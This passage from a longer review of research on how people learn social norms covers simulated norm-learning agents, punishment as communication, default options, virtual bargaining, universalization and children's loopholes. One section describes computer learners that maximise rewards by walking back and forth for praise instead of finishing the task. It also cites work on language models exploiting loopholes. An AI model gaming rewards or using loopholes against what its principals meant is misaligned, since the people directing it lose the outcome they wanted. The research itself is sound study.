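Inverse planning can also work for a learner that isn't human, at least in a small world. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) simulated agents that gather apples beside a river. Apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many or let the river get dirty. Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, nobody was allowed to pick apples where few were left, and a cleaner had to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty.

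A fourth agent started without knowing the norms and watched the others. It assumed they all followed the same norms and otherwise gathered apples as efficiently as they could. For each of 68 possible norms, it compared how likely their actions would be with and without that norm, much as the newcomer did with the lawn. No agent punished another, and Oldenburg and Tan had given the agents a built-in preference for complying.

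After 300 steps, the learner assigned at least 95% probability to about four of the five norms on average. Earlier systems that learned by trial and error, without modeling others' goals, needed millions of steps. But about two-thirds of the norms the learner inferred did not exist, and the share was 94% when the others followed only one norm.

Some of these errors came from situations that never arose. For instance, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the cleaner kept the river from ever getting that dirty. No agent had a chance to break such a rule, so their behaviour was no evidence for it. Other errors came from judging each norm separately, so the learner could believe in several overlapping rules when one would have explained everything. A newcomer would make a similar mistake by weighing the rule about the lawn without considering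 mud.

The learner also missed a real norm. A farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but often couldn't catch up with the cleaner. The learner took the missed payments as evidence against the norm and gave it a probability of only 0.4. People would usually notice that the farmer was trying to pay.

In a simulation where new agents replaced old ones, prohibitions were easier to pass on than obligations. The ban on picking scarce apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600. All six agents displayed the prohibition, while only two had the role each obligation applied to. The design may have contributed, since agents chose again every ten steps which norms to follow and sometimes abandoned a long task halfway.

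In a final experiment, three agents started with no norms. They watched one another, tried out rules they thought might exist, and eventually agreed on some, many of which served no purpose. Like the children who protested when Max moved a snail shell the wrong way, the agents expected norms and inferred rules that did not yet exist.

### What the learner must already know

All these models give the learner a good deal of information before the first observation.

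| Model | What the learner is given | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Ong | One possible norm in words, and how norms and desires affect actions | Whether the norm exists, and what each person wants |
| Lopez-Brau | Where the objects were before, that someone moved them on purpose, and the effort involved | What that person wants others to do |
| Ho and colleagues | The players' goals, and the positions a norm could refer to | Which positions the norm favours |
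| Oldenburg and Tan | What others gain and lose by their actions, and 68 possible norms | Which norms the others follow |

The newcomer has to know people's goals, because walking round the lawn is a detour for someone going to the café but not for someone out for a stroll. The newcomer also has to know that people dislike getting mud on their shoes. A learner who didn't know this would draw the same conclusion whether people avoided a wet lawn or a dry one, and would infer a rule far too often.

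The newcomer's inference also depends on which rules she considers possible, because the two detours fit both a ban on taking the short cut and a ban on stepping on the grass at all. She can be fairly confident that she shouldn't take the short cut, but she still doesn't know whether she may sit on the grass.

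## What people learn from punishment and correction

The newcomer could find out whether sitting on the grass is allowed by trying it. Suppose she sits down with a sandwich, takes off her shoes and phones a friend, and a passing colleague frowns. She now has some reason to think she did something wrong, but she can't tell from the frown whether it was the sitting, the shoes, the sandwich or the call. The frown may also have had nothing to do with her.

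A learner who gets a reward or punishment has to work out which of her recent acts earned it, which is known as the credit problem. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a pigeon that receives food just after walking towards a hopper. The pigeon may also have flapped its wings three seconds earlier, and it can't tell from the food which act mattered. Laboratory animals often pick up a useless habit because it happened to come before a reward.

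### Cost or message

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people learn from sanctions. In the first, a sanction is an unpleasant consequence to avoid. A newcomer stays off the grass after a colleague frowns at her for walking on it, much as she would avoid nettles after being stung. In the second, a sanction is a deliberate message, and the newcomer tries to work out what her colleague wanted her to understand.

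The accounts differ on how the learner behaves once the punisher leaves. In an example from *Social is special*, a father scolds his daughter for hoarding her toys and praises her for sharing them. If she shares only for the praise, she has no reason to continue once he is gone. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, she may keep sharing and look for other ways to do it.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used a task in which the two accounts call for different feedback. A virtual dog had to walk four steps along a path to a house without entering the garden. People responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding at −0.5, nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5.

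Suppose a teacher gives a dog a treat for every step towards a house and a scolding for every step back. This makes it clear that the teacher wants the dog to go to the house. But a dog that only wants to maximise its rewards can earn more by stepping back and forth on the way. Walking straight to the house earns 4 points and ends the day. Each step back followed by a step forward adds half a point, so in a day of ten steps the dog can do this three times, still reach the house, and earn 5.5. With no limit on its steps, it would earn the most by never going in.

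In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback with at least one loop of this kind. About 15 of them rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any part of the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to tell it where it was allowed to be.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people would correct the problem once they saw a dog exploiting it. They had three groups of 180 people train computer-controlled learners for ten game days. Some learners maximised rewards, and others treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path. The learners that treated feedback as evidence usually went on to enter the house, but the reward-maximisers often walked up and down collecting praise. Their teachers saw this but did not cut the rewards for the early steps. The results were similar when the learner was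 a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without muddying the carpet.

The teachers may have seen the problem but been unable to fix it, since it is hard to design rewards without loops. That would explain why they didn't adapt, but not why nearly all of them started with feedback that works as a message. In another experiment, the dog improved regardless of people's feedback, and they gradually rewarded it less. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the longest loop no longer reliably produced a net reward. This also fits the idea that people use feedback as a message, because a teacher has less to communicate to a dog that already knows the way.

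These experiments are about teachers. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) studied how people understand punishment. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, they found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. *Punishment*, a conference summary of the research, adds that in some situations people prefer punishments that leave the offender no worse off. A punishment may not achieve what people expect of it.

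People can even take praise as a bad sign. Ho and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which people took praise as a good sign if the teacher didn't know their ability. If the teacher did know it, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher who praises modest work doesn't expect much of them. This is hard to explain if praise is just a reward.

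### Judging the rule and the punisher together

If a sanction tells a newcomer something about the rules, she has to consider who it came from. Suppose she walks on the grass without knowing whether a rule forbids it. If there is a rule, any colleague would frown at her 60% of the time. If there isn't, a friend would frown 5% of the time, but a rival might do so 30% of the time. A friend's frown therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 12, while a rival's only doubles them.

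Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a model of this reasoning. It applies inverse planning to punishment, and assumes that an authority chooses the response with the highest utility:

U(response) = α_self × U_self + α_target × U_target + α_justice × U_justice

U_self is how much the response benefits or harms the authority, U_target is the harm to the person punished, and U_justice is how well the severity fits the wrongness of the act. Each α is the weight the authority gives to one of these terms. The observer sees only the response and has to infer the three weights and the wrongness of the act together.

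The researchers tested the model with stories about invented societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". The 358 participants in the first study rated how wrong daxing was, and how just, biased and selfish Paji was, before and after learning what Paji did.

Punishment made people think worse of the act, especially if they had no view of it and believed that the authority cared about justice. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness when the authority did not particularly care about justice, but their published coefficients suggest that the effect shrank by only a little under half. When people already thought the act was harmless, they mostly changed their minds about the authority, judging it unjust and biased against the offender.

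In a second study with 535 people, the authority was sometimes an ally or a competitor of the offender. People learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, because neither had a personal motive to do so. With its settings fixed by the first study, the model predicted changes in beliefs about wrongness in the later studies with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a simple regression on the harshness of the punishment.

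More punishment doesn't always bring people closer to agreement. In a fourth study, all participants saw an authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four successive days. People who started with no view of daxing but trusted the authority ended up agreeing with those who had been told it was wrong. People who had been told it was harmless remained two points away from that group on a seven-point scale. Those told it was harmless and those told it was wrong also ended up 1.7 points apart in their views of the authority, though neither group had a firm view of it at the start. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe said that an authority has the best chance of teaching if the punishment looks proportionate and seems to come from care for the offender.

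It was easier to tell which act was being punished in the stories than it is in an office, because the stories stated that Paji was punishing Tudo for daxing. In the dog experiments, too, the act was clear because each response followed a single step.

### Learning a foreign culture's norms by trial and error

Savani and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential learning of cultural norms*, gave adults a task closer to what a newcomer faces. In three studies, participants read about a long series of situations from a foreign culture in which someone tries to influence them. In each situation, they decided whether to comply and were then told, without explanation, whether most locals would have thought their choice appropriate.

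People with stronger implicit aptitude, such as the ability to recognise patterns, improved more. Explicit aptitude, such as reasoning ability, did not predict improvement in these studies. In three more studies, where participants learned how to greet people, pattern recognition mattered most when reasoning was difficult, for example because there were several cues or the feedback was inconsistent. In a seventh study, pattern recognition mattered less when the feedback came late. *Metacognition fosters cultural learning* (Morris, Savani and Fincher, 2020), an earlier paper that used the same method, found that people also learn better if they monitor their own thinking.

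The best figures on the speed of learning come from *Stress Reactivity and Sociocultural Learning* (Madan, Savani and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kind of task. The researchers asked 59 students in Singapore to respond as Americans would to 50 different situations. In one, a good friend wants to go out for all-you-can-eat Chinese food when the student would rather order pizza. Giving way was correct in 48% of the situations, so a student who guessed, or always gave the same answer, would get about half right. The students averaged 55.1% correct. Those with a genetic disposition to react strongly to stress improved from about 50% to over 60%, perhaps because being wrong bothered them more, but the sample was very small for a genetic study. The others showed no reliable improvement after 50 corrections.

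A simpler norm was easier to learn. In another task, students imagined moving to Kyrgyzstan and had to greet 80 people with a wave or a nod. The invented rule was to wave outdoors and nod indoors. Students also saw whether it was day or night and whether the person was sitting or standing, neither of which mattered. The feedback was wrong on 20% of trials. In Madan and colleagues' fitted model, accuracy among the 175 students rose from about 66% at the start to 74% at the end.

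An ideal learner who knew that the greeting depended on exactly one of the three cues, and that one response in five was misleading, would learn much faster than the students did. A rule based on the wrong cue disagrees with the true rule on half the trials. On those trials, accurate feedback favours the true rule by 4 to 1, and misleading feedback favours the wrong one by the same ratio. After about 11 trials, the evidence would on average favour the true rule over any one such wrong rule by 100 to 1. The students didn't know how many cues mattered or how often the feedback was wrong, and some may have looked for a rule in the faces, so much of their difficulty was in not knowing what kind of rule to look for.

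Recognising patterns helped participants more than reasoning did, but this doesn't necessarily count against the message account. The words "Correct" and "Wrong" came from a computer program, so there was no person whose motives participants could consider. The task therefore shows how people learn when they can't ask what the corrector meant.

### When a group's reactions conflict with its actions

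Very young children sometimes treat disapproval as a consequence to avoid. In a study by Repacholi and Meltzoff, 18-month-olds saw one adult do something with an object and another get angry about it. They then copied the action less, but only if the angry adult could see them. If they had simply learned that the action was wrong, it shouldn't have mattered whether that adult could see them.

*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* compared a group's reactions with its behaviour. Forty-four three-year-olds watched videos of adults getting a toy out of a box. Four adults used a slow method with pointless steps, then a fifth used one that was more than three times as fast. The four either praised the fifth adult, showed disapproval or did not react. Another group of children watched each method three times and saw no reaction. Each child then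 tried three different boxes.

| Group's reaction to the fifth adult | Boxes, out of three, on which children first tried the group's method |
|---|---|
| Praise ("that's a great way to do it!") | 2.91 |
| Disapproval ("that's not how you do it!") | 2.81 |
| None | 2.45 |
| None, with each method shown three times | 2.18 |

The children followed what the group did, whatever it said about the fast method. But the group's words and actions conflicted only in the praise condition, because a group that disapproves of the fast method and uses the slow one is consistent. Even the praise did not imply that the slow method was wrong, so a child could reasonably think both were fine and choose the one most people used. Each condition also had only 11 children, and they copied the group so often when it showed no reaction that disapproval could hardly have increased the copying.

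Also, the reactions were aimed at somebody else, and a parent's frown at the child might have had more effect. In studies of adults, what a group approves of tends to predict people's attitudes and intentions better than how the group behaves, but those studies mostly rely on self-reports.

### How much one correction can teach

Suppose the newcomer can think of eight equally likely causes of the frown on the lawn, and exactly one is right. From the frown alone, she has a one in eight chance of picking it. If she leaves out four of them on her next visit, she can infer that the cause is among the four she kept if she gets another frown, and among the four she dropped if she doesn't. Each visit like this halves the list, so she needs three to find the cause.

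That works only if people always frown at a breach and never frown otherwise. If they let half of all breaches pass, a visit without a frown raises the chance that she has dropped the offending act only from 1/2 to 2/3. She therefore has to know how to interpret the absence of a frown. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that interpret a trainer's feedback, or lack of it, according to the strategy the trainer seems to be using.

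She can learn much more from a single frown if she knows something about the person frowning. Suppose the colleague watched her sit down, unwrap the sandwich and make the call without reacting, then frowned when she took off her shoes. If he knows the local norms and reacts promptly to any breach, taking off her shoes must be what broke one. But she has to assume that he was paying attention throughout, that he had no grudge against her, and that he meant her to notice. If he had only just looked up, she can learn very little from the timing.

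A spoken correction such as "Shoes on, please" removes most of this uncertainty, but she still has to judge how far the rule extends, such as whether it covers sandals or bare feet under a desk. If the correction is unspoken, she also needs to have thought of the right explanation. If the colleague frowned because she was sitting in the middle of the lunchtime football pitch, and she hasn't thought of that, she might come back with her shoes on and no sandwich, sit in the same place, and get the same frown.

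## How listeners fill in the limits of a request

Most people leave a stranger's coffee alone on their first trip to the café without needing a frown to stop them, and most would say that taking it never crossed their mind. They may be right, because bad options may seldom occur to people. But the colleague can also think of an option nobody mentioned, such as charging an expensive lunch to her boss's card along with the coffee, and reject it because she can tell that he would object.

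### Options that do not come to mind

In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, the psychologist Jonathan Phillips imagines a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. The traveller could call a friend or hail a taxi, but could also hijack the next car, sell the broken one in exchange for a lift, or try to levitate. The options are endless, so instead of going through them all and crossing out the bad ones, people seem to start from a short list.

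Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, looked for signs of this list by putting people under time pressure. Participants read stories like the traveller's and judged whether each of 144 actions was possible. Half had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect. The time limit made no real difference to answers about ordinary actions, such as taking a taxi. But people in a hurry called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives somewhat different figures for immoral actions alone, with up to half in a hurry and a quarter after reflection. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, found the effect again in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect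 data.

Even in a hurry, people called hijacking a car possible at least half the time. The researchers also showed participants the hijacking option, so the experiment measured how people react to a bad option that someone else has thought of. It doesn't directly show that people fail to think of such options themselves. And "you can't do that" can mean either that an act is impossible or that it isn't allowed, so a hurried participant may have judged whether the act was allowed instead of whether it was possible.

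A follow-up, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, suggests that this confusion may be part of how people think. In one of its 12 stories, Emily is about to serve a cake she baked for her son's class when she discovers that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead, lie about the nuts, postpone the party for a month, or zap the nuts out of the cake. Participants answered one of five questions about each action, such as whether it was morally acceptable or whether Emily should do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they took longer. People were also more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were not permissible when they answered quickly.

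People may therefore have one rough sense of what is worth considering, and need time to tell what is wrong from what is silly or impossible. But someone in a rush might give the same crude answer to almost any question, which would also raise the correlations.

Young children confuse these things even without a time limit. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 80 children and 101 adults about characters with problems, such as Melissa, who doesn't want to go to school. She might snap her fingers and make it Saturday (impossible), take her mother along to every class (improbable), go in her pyjamas (unconventional), or lie that the school is closed (immoral). The table shows how often people said each kind of event could happen in real life.

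| Kind of event | Children aged 3 to 5 | Children aged 6 to 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Improbable | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Unconventional | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Immoral | 53% | 89% | 96% |

Nearly half the time, the youngest children said that immoral things could not happen, but they said the same of improbable and unconventional things about as often. They seem to have ruled out anything abnormal, without singling out what was wrong. They also said that about half of the impossible events were not okay to do.

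Children might have taken "could happen" to mean "is likely to happen". Shtulman and Phillips therefore asked 74 children and 78 adults whether each event would require magic, or whether the person could get punished for it, and found the same pattern. Children seem to start with a small set of normal events and only later learn the different reasons why other events fall outside it.

### How an option gets onto the list

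Phillips, Morris and Cushman reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences in *How We Know What Not To Think* (2019) and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. They describe people's basic sense of what is possible as "a first draft of what we would choose" (quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Choice and Memory*).

Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested a more exact version of this idea in nine experiments with 3,972 Americans, reported in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They distinguish two ways of judging an action. People can work out what it would lead to now, which is accurate but slow, or go by how well it has turned out on average in the past, which takes almost no effort but ignores anything special about the present. The researchers propose that past averages determine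 which options come to mind, and that people then work out the consequences of only those few.

One experiment separated these two kinds of value by having 185 participants imagine that they had just had dental surgery and could not eat anything moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they liked it in general and how well it suited their situation. For general liking, 66% of the foods scored above the midpoint and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below. People had mostly thought of dinners they liked, including many they couldn't eat after the surgery.

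A simulation shows why it usually works well to consider only a few options that have been good in the past. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, thinking one through takes one unit of time, and carrying one out takes 25. An agent with 1,025 units could think through all 1,000 and act once, or act 41 times from habit. If it considered the 12 options with the best past results each time, it could act 27 times and choose fairly well. Whenever past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the simulated agents got the most reward by considering 2 to 12 options. People in the experiments typically reported considering 2 to 4.

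On this account, taking the stranger's cup doesn't occur to the colleague because she has never benefited from taking strangers' cups. An experienced thief has, and might notice the cup straight away. The mechanism therefore stores the results of earlier learning, from sanctions and other sources, rather than supplying norms itself, and it saves people from having to think about those results again.

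The dinner experiment also suggests when it will fail. A newcomer who has worked for years in offices where anyone could use any mug will readily think of using the accountant's mug, just as the surgery patients thought of steak. Sometimes people also should think about bad options. A café owner deciding where to put the tip jar should consider theft. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger argue that people can adjust what they think about to suit the problem.

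### What a place brings to mind

Place must affect which options come to mind, as well as past success, since the colleague thinks of different things in a café and in a library. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) studied how places bring norms to mind by showing 119 adults photographs of everyday scenes, including a restaurant, a beach and a boardroom. Participants had a minute per photograph to type what they were supposed to do there, allowed to do, or not allowed to do.

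People came up with an average of 6.4 prescriptions (norms that tell them to do something) and 5.0 prohibitions, and they agreed less about the prohibitions. Malle and his co-authors compared the ten most common prescriptions and ten most common prohibitions from each scene. They found that 87.5% of these prescriptions appeared for only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions.

In a second study, people saw a scene and then a series of actions, and said whether they were supposed, allowed or forbidden to do each one there. The table gives the average time they took to say yes.

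| Type of norm | Actions that others had listed for this scene | Actions that others had listed for other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 1.09 seconds | 1.33 seconds |
| Permission | 1.10 seconds | 1.32 seconds |
| Prohibition | 1.52 seconds | 1.37 seconds |

People recognised a scene's own prescriptions quickly, as if they had begun to think of them when the picture appeared. They showed no such advantage for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues suggest that people usually retrieve a prohibition only once they have considered the act. A bather may have reason to wonder whether nudity is allowed, since only some beaches permit it, but would waste effort by recalling at every beach that murder is prohibited.

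Malle and his co-authors can't explain why people were slower to recognise a scene's own prohibitions than those from elsewhere, and they have found no difference in a replication that is still under way. Negative wording such as "not allowed" takes longer to process, but people were also slow to recognise prohibitions when the question used "forbidden". The eight scenes were mostly safe places, and people might well think of prohibitions first in a more dangerous one, such as a chemistry laboratory.

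If they are right, the colleague can avoid many breaches in the café by following a few prescriptions, without having any prohibition in mind. Seeing the counter makes her think of queueing, ordering and paying. By standing at the back of the queue she avoids pushing in, and by paying for her cup she avoids stealing it.

### Working out what the speaker would want

Suppose the café downstairs is closed. There is a vending machine in the lobby, another café five minutes' walk away and a better one twenty minutes away. All three come to mind easily and no norm rules any of them out, so the colleague has to think about what her boss would want.

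The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners get from what speakers say to what they mean. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation contribute what its purpose calls for, and that listeners can count on this. In one of Grice's examples, someone beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be no help if the garage were closed, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it is open. Similarly, the colleague can infer that her boss wants a cup of coffee soon, and not a sack of beans. But this reasoning recovers what a speaker had in mind, and her boss probably hadn't thought about what she should do if the café was closed.

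Misyak, Chater and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people fill such gaps by virtual bargaining. Each person considers what the two of them would agree to if they could discuss it, then acts as though they had agreed. The listener therefore needs some idea of which agreement they would reach. A standard answer, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is that they would choose the option with the largest product of their two gains, each measured against having no agreement.

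| Option | Boss's gain | Colleague's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Café five minutes away | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Better café twenty minutes away | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The boss would benefit most from the distant café and the colleague from the vending machine, but they would settle on the café five minutes away. If he has a meeting in ten minutes, though, coffee from that café might arrive too late to be worth more than 1 to him. The product then falls to 3, and she should use the machine. She can work this out without being told, but only if she knows about the meeting and has a fair idea of how much he dislikes machine coffee.

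The imagined bargain leaves out the stranger with the full cup, which is a serious gap. If the boss and the colleague would both gain from taking his coffee, and neither minded, Nash's rule might well recommend it. Bargaining between speaker and listener can explain limits that protect the speaker's money or time, but it protects a stranger only if one of them cares about him or fears the consequences, or if the listener imagines him taking part in the bargain.

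### What if everybody did it?

Another way to take account of people outside the conversation is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, tested whether people reason like this. In one story, a fisherman wants to use a new, more powerful hook. A single hook does no harm, but if many people used one, the lake would run out of fish. Participants thought it less acceptable for him to use the hook if many others wanted to use it too, even though his own fishing would do no more damage. Children showed a similar pattern.

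Some limits on the coffee errand seem to depend on this kind of thinking. Suppose the café puts out 200 free sachets of sugar for its 100 daily customers. If the colleague took 20 back to the office, her boss would be pleased and nobody would go short. But if all 100 customers took 20, they would need 2,000. Many people would feel that she shouldn't take them, even though no one has forbidden it.

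The same reasoning can show when it is acceptable to break a norm. A customer who has paid for a coffee and only needs a lid can usually step past the queue to ask for one. If everyone in that position did so, the queue would move almost as fast as before, but if everyone pushed in to order, it would break down. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about queue-jumping in a range of situations and found that they didn't treat the norm as absolute (*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*). Children also become more willing with age to accept breaking a moral rule when it has good consequences, according to earlier research cited by Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*.

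### Loopholes

Someone who has worked out what a speaker wants may still prefer not to do it, and so follow only the literal words of the request. In an example from Bridgers and colleagues, a mother tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl moves her toys onto the bed, where she can keep playing with them.

Loopholes are a good test of whether understanding a limit is the same as respecting it, because a person has to understand a lot to exploit one deliberately. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) summarises the requirements from later work by Bridgers and her co-authors: the person must represent her own goal, infer the speaker's, recognise that they conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. A child who honestly misunderstood her mother might also put her toys on the bed. But honest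 mistakes should sometimes work against the child, for example when she puts away toys she could have kept out. If her misreadings always leave her with something to play with, she probably knows what her mother meant.

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents reported that 45% of the children were currently using loopholes and another 15% had done so in the past. Children who used loopholes typically did so every few days to every few weeks. One child whose parent asked for "some reading" read a single sentence. Another was told to stop jumping on "that couch" and moved to a different couch.

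On average, children started looking for loopholes at 5.6 years, did it most at 7.4 and stopped at 9.3. These ages seem to come from the 62 children who had already stopped. That would exclude teenagers who still look for loopholes, so the average stopping age is probably too low. The share of children who ever look for loopholes may also be higher than the reported 60%, because some of the youngest had not yet reached the usual starting age. But the parents had just read a definition with examples, which may have led them to count a few honest misunderstandings as loopholes.

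The same researchers tested whether loopholes keep children out of trouble. They had 55 adults read stories in which a child complied with a parent's request, defied it or found a loophole, then rate the consequences on a scale from 0 to 3. The adults rated loopholes 0.65 points below defiance for how much trouble the child would be in, and 0.68 points below for how upset the parent would be. They also expected the parent to find loopholes funnier than defiance. In a pilot study, 20 children judged how much trouble the child would be in. Those aged four to six rated loopholes 0.61 points below defiance, and those aged six to ten rated them 1.16 points below. One of the older children explained that the girl in the story was "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

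*Learning Loopholes* reports larger studies, with 733 participants in total. According to BOLD, a website about child development, 108 children aged four to nine judged scenarios such as one in which a father tells his son to get in the tub, and the boy climbs into the empty tub and keeps playing. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* reports that four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as defiance, while children aged five to eight expected it to bring less. In another of the studies, children predicted that others would be more likely to use a loophole when their goals conflicted with the parent's. This is consistent with children seeing loopholes as a choice rather than a failure to understand, though the study measured their predictions about others, not their own behavior. Older children were also better at inventing loopholes.

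### Understanding without caring

We can describe the girl's choice with a simple sum, similar to the one for a driver who finds a chair in a parking space:

U(a) = own gain + φ × mother's gain − trouble

The number φ measures how much the girl cares about what her mother wants. The values in the table are invented. The last two columns differ only in φ, and in both the girl understands her mother perfectly.

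| What the girl does | Own gain | Mother's gain | Trouble | U if φ = 0.25 | U if φ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys away | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Piles them on the bed | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves them on the floor | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The child uses the loophole if she cares a little and tidies up if she cares a lot. She could also tidy up without caring more, if the loophole would get her into as much trouble as defiance. Someone who sees only the tidy room can't tell why she tidied it. Even a child who uses the loophole cares about something, since she makes some effort to avoid openly refusing.

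The discount for loopholes also seems to depend on what is at stake. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues proposed that it would not hold when someone uses a loophole to get out of a moral obligation. A later version of the paper replicated the usual discount and, as its subtitle puts it, found that moral contexts increase the cost of intentional misunderstandings. A colleague may get a laugh for bringing back a tiny espresso because her boss only said "a coffee", but she would not get one for taking the stranger's cup and explaining that nobody had told her to pay.

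### The letter and the spirit

People can also break the letter of an instruction while keeping to its spirit, which is the reverse of using a loophole. Someone who heats up fish in the office kitchen at midnight, when nobody will be in for two days, violates the notice against it but causes none of the problems it was meant to prevent. Bridgers and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw in which children aged four to ten became more likely with age to think that a person who broke only the letter of a rule deserved gentler treatment than one who broke both letter and spirit.

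Adults don't always favour the spirit of a rule, though. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, surveyed people in 15 countries and found that they relied mainly on a rule's letter when deciding which acts violated it. Legal experts did so more than other people. In a further experiment, pairs of players who couldn't talk to each other judged cases more literally when they had an incentive to give the same answer. People may disagree about a rule's purpose, but they can usually tell what its words mean, so relying on the wording helps them reach the same answer.

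These findings are compatible because the studies asked different questions. A person can think that the midnight cook broke the rule and that nobody should scold him for it. The number of people who have to interpret the words also matters. The 40 employees who have to follow a kitchen notice may never discuss it, and they will agree more often if they all go by the text. An employee whose boss asks her for a coffee only has to coordinate with him, and he will judge the result by what he wanted.

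### Which limits each mechanism explains

The colleague probably never thinks of taking the stranger's cup. If she does, perhaps because the café is closing and it is the last cup, she needs a norm she already knows, and some reason to respect it, to rule it out. Thinking about her boss will help only if he would mind. She queues because seeing the café brings queueing to mind. Her choice between the vending machine and the other cafés depends on what she and her boss would agree on, and the limit on sugar sachets depends on what would happen if everyone helped themselves.

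None of this keeps her from using the accountant's mug, which comes to mind as easily as any other. Her boss would object if he knew, but she can't work that out by imagining a conversation with him, because she doesn't know the mug belongs to anyone. Asking herself what would happen if everyone borrowed an unused mug doesn't reveal the problem either, because they would all have something to drink from.

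The boss also considers only a few options, and this influences what he says. He doesn't warn her about the stranger's cup because taking it hasn't occurred to him either, just as Searle's customer doesn't think to rule out concrete. Leaving such things unsaid works as long as both people overlook much the same options. If the listener's experience has been very different, she may consider an option that he would have forbidden if he had thought of it, and he will have no reason to think of it until she comes back.

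If she comes back with the wrong drink, he needs to know whether she misunderstood him or didn't care. Suppose he wanted a large coffee and she hands him the espresso. If she misunderstood, he can say "a large one, please" and expect a large coffee next time. If she resents running errands for him, a clearer request may not help, because she may bring a large decaf.

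## How norm learning differs between societies

The colleague may also have brought the tiny espresso because that is what "a coffee" means where she grew up. Societies could differ in three ways that would matter to her. They may have different norms, or they may share norms but hold them more or less strictly, so that an act that draws a frown in one place passes without comment in another. People may also learn norms differently, for example by listening to instructions instead of watching others.

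Two children who learn in the same way will end up with different norms if the people around them behave differently, so different norms are not evidence of different ways of learning.

### What people find acceptable in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of everyday norms, covering 25,422 adults in 90 societies. The researchers paired 15 ordinary acts, such as eating, singing, flirting and arguing, with ten settings, such as a library, a bus, a job interview and a funeral. Each participant rated some of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

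The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed on what was wrong with an act. The researchers asked some participants whether someone who disapproved of the act would find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. They then split the societies in half by how much weight people gave to care and liberty compared with loyalty, authority and purity. Across the 150 combinations, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. People in both halves tended to see kissing in a job interview as vulgar and laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate.

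Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people who move abroad will probably find that everyday acts are judged much as they are at home. This may be true of the acts they studied, but they had to choose acts and settings that people in all 90 societies would recognise. Norms about clothing could easily have given a different result. Most societies have them, but as Heyes points out, the required items range from penis sheaths to powdered wigs. The participants were also young, with an average age of 27, and at least 55% were students, who may agree with one another across countries more than their grandparents would.

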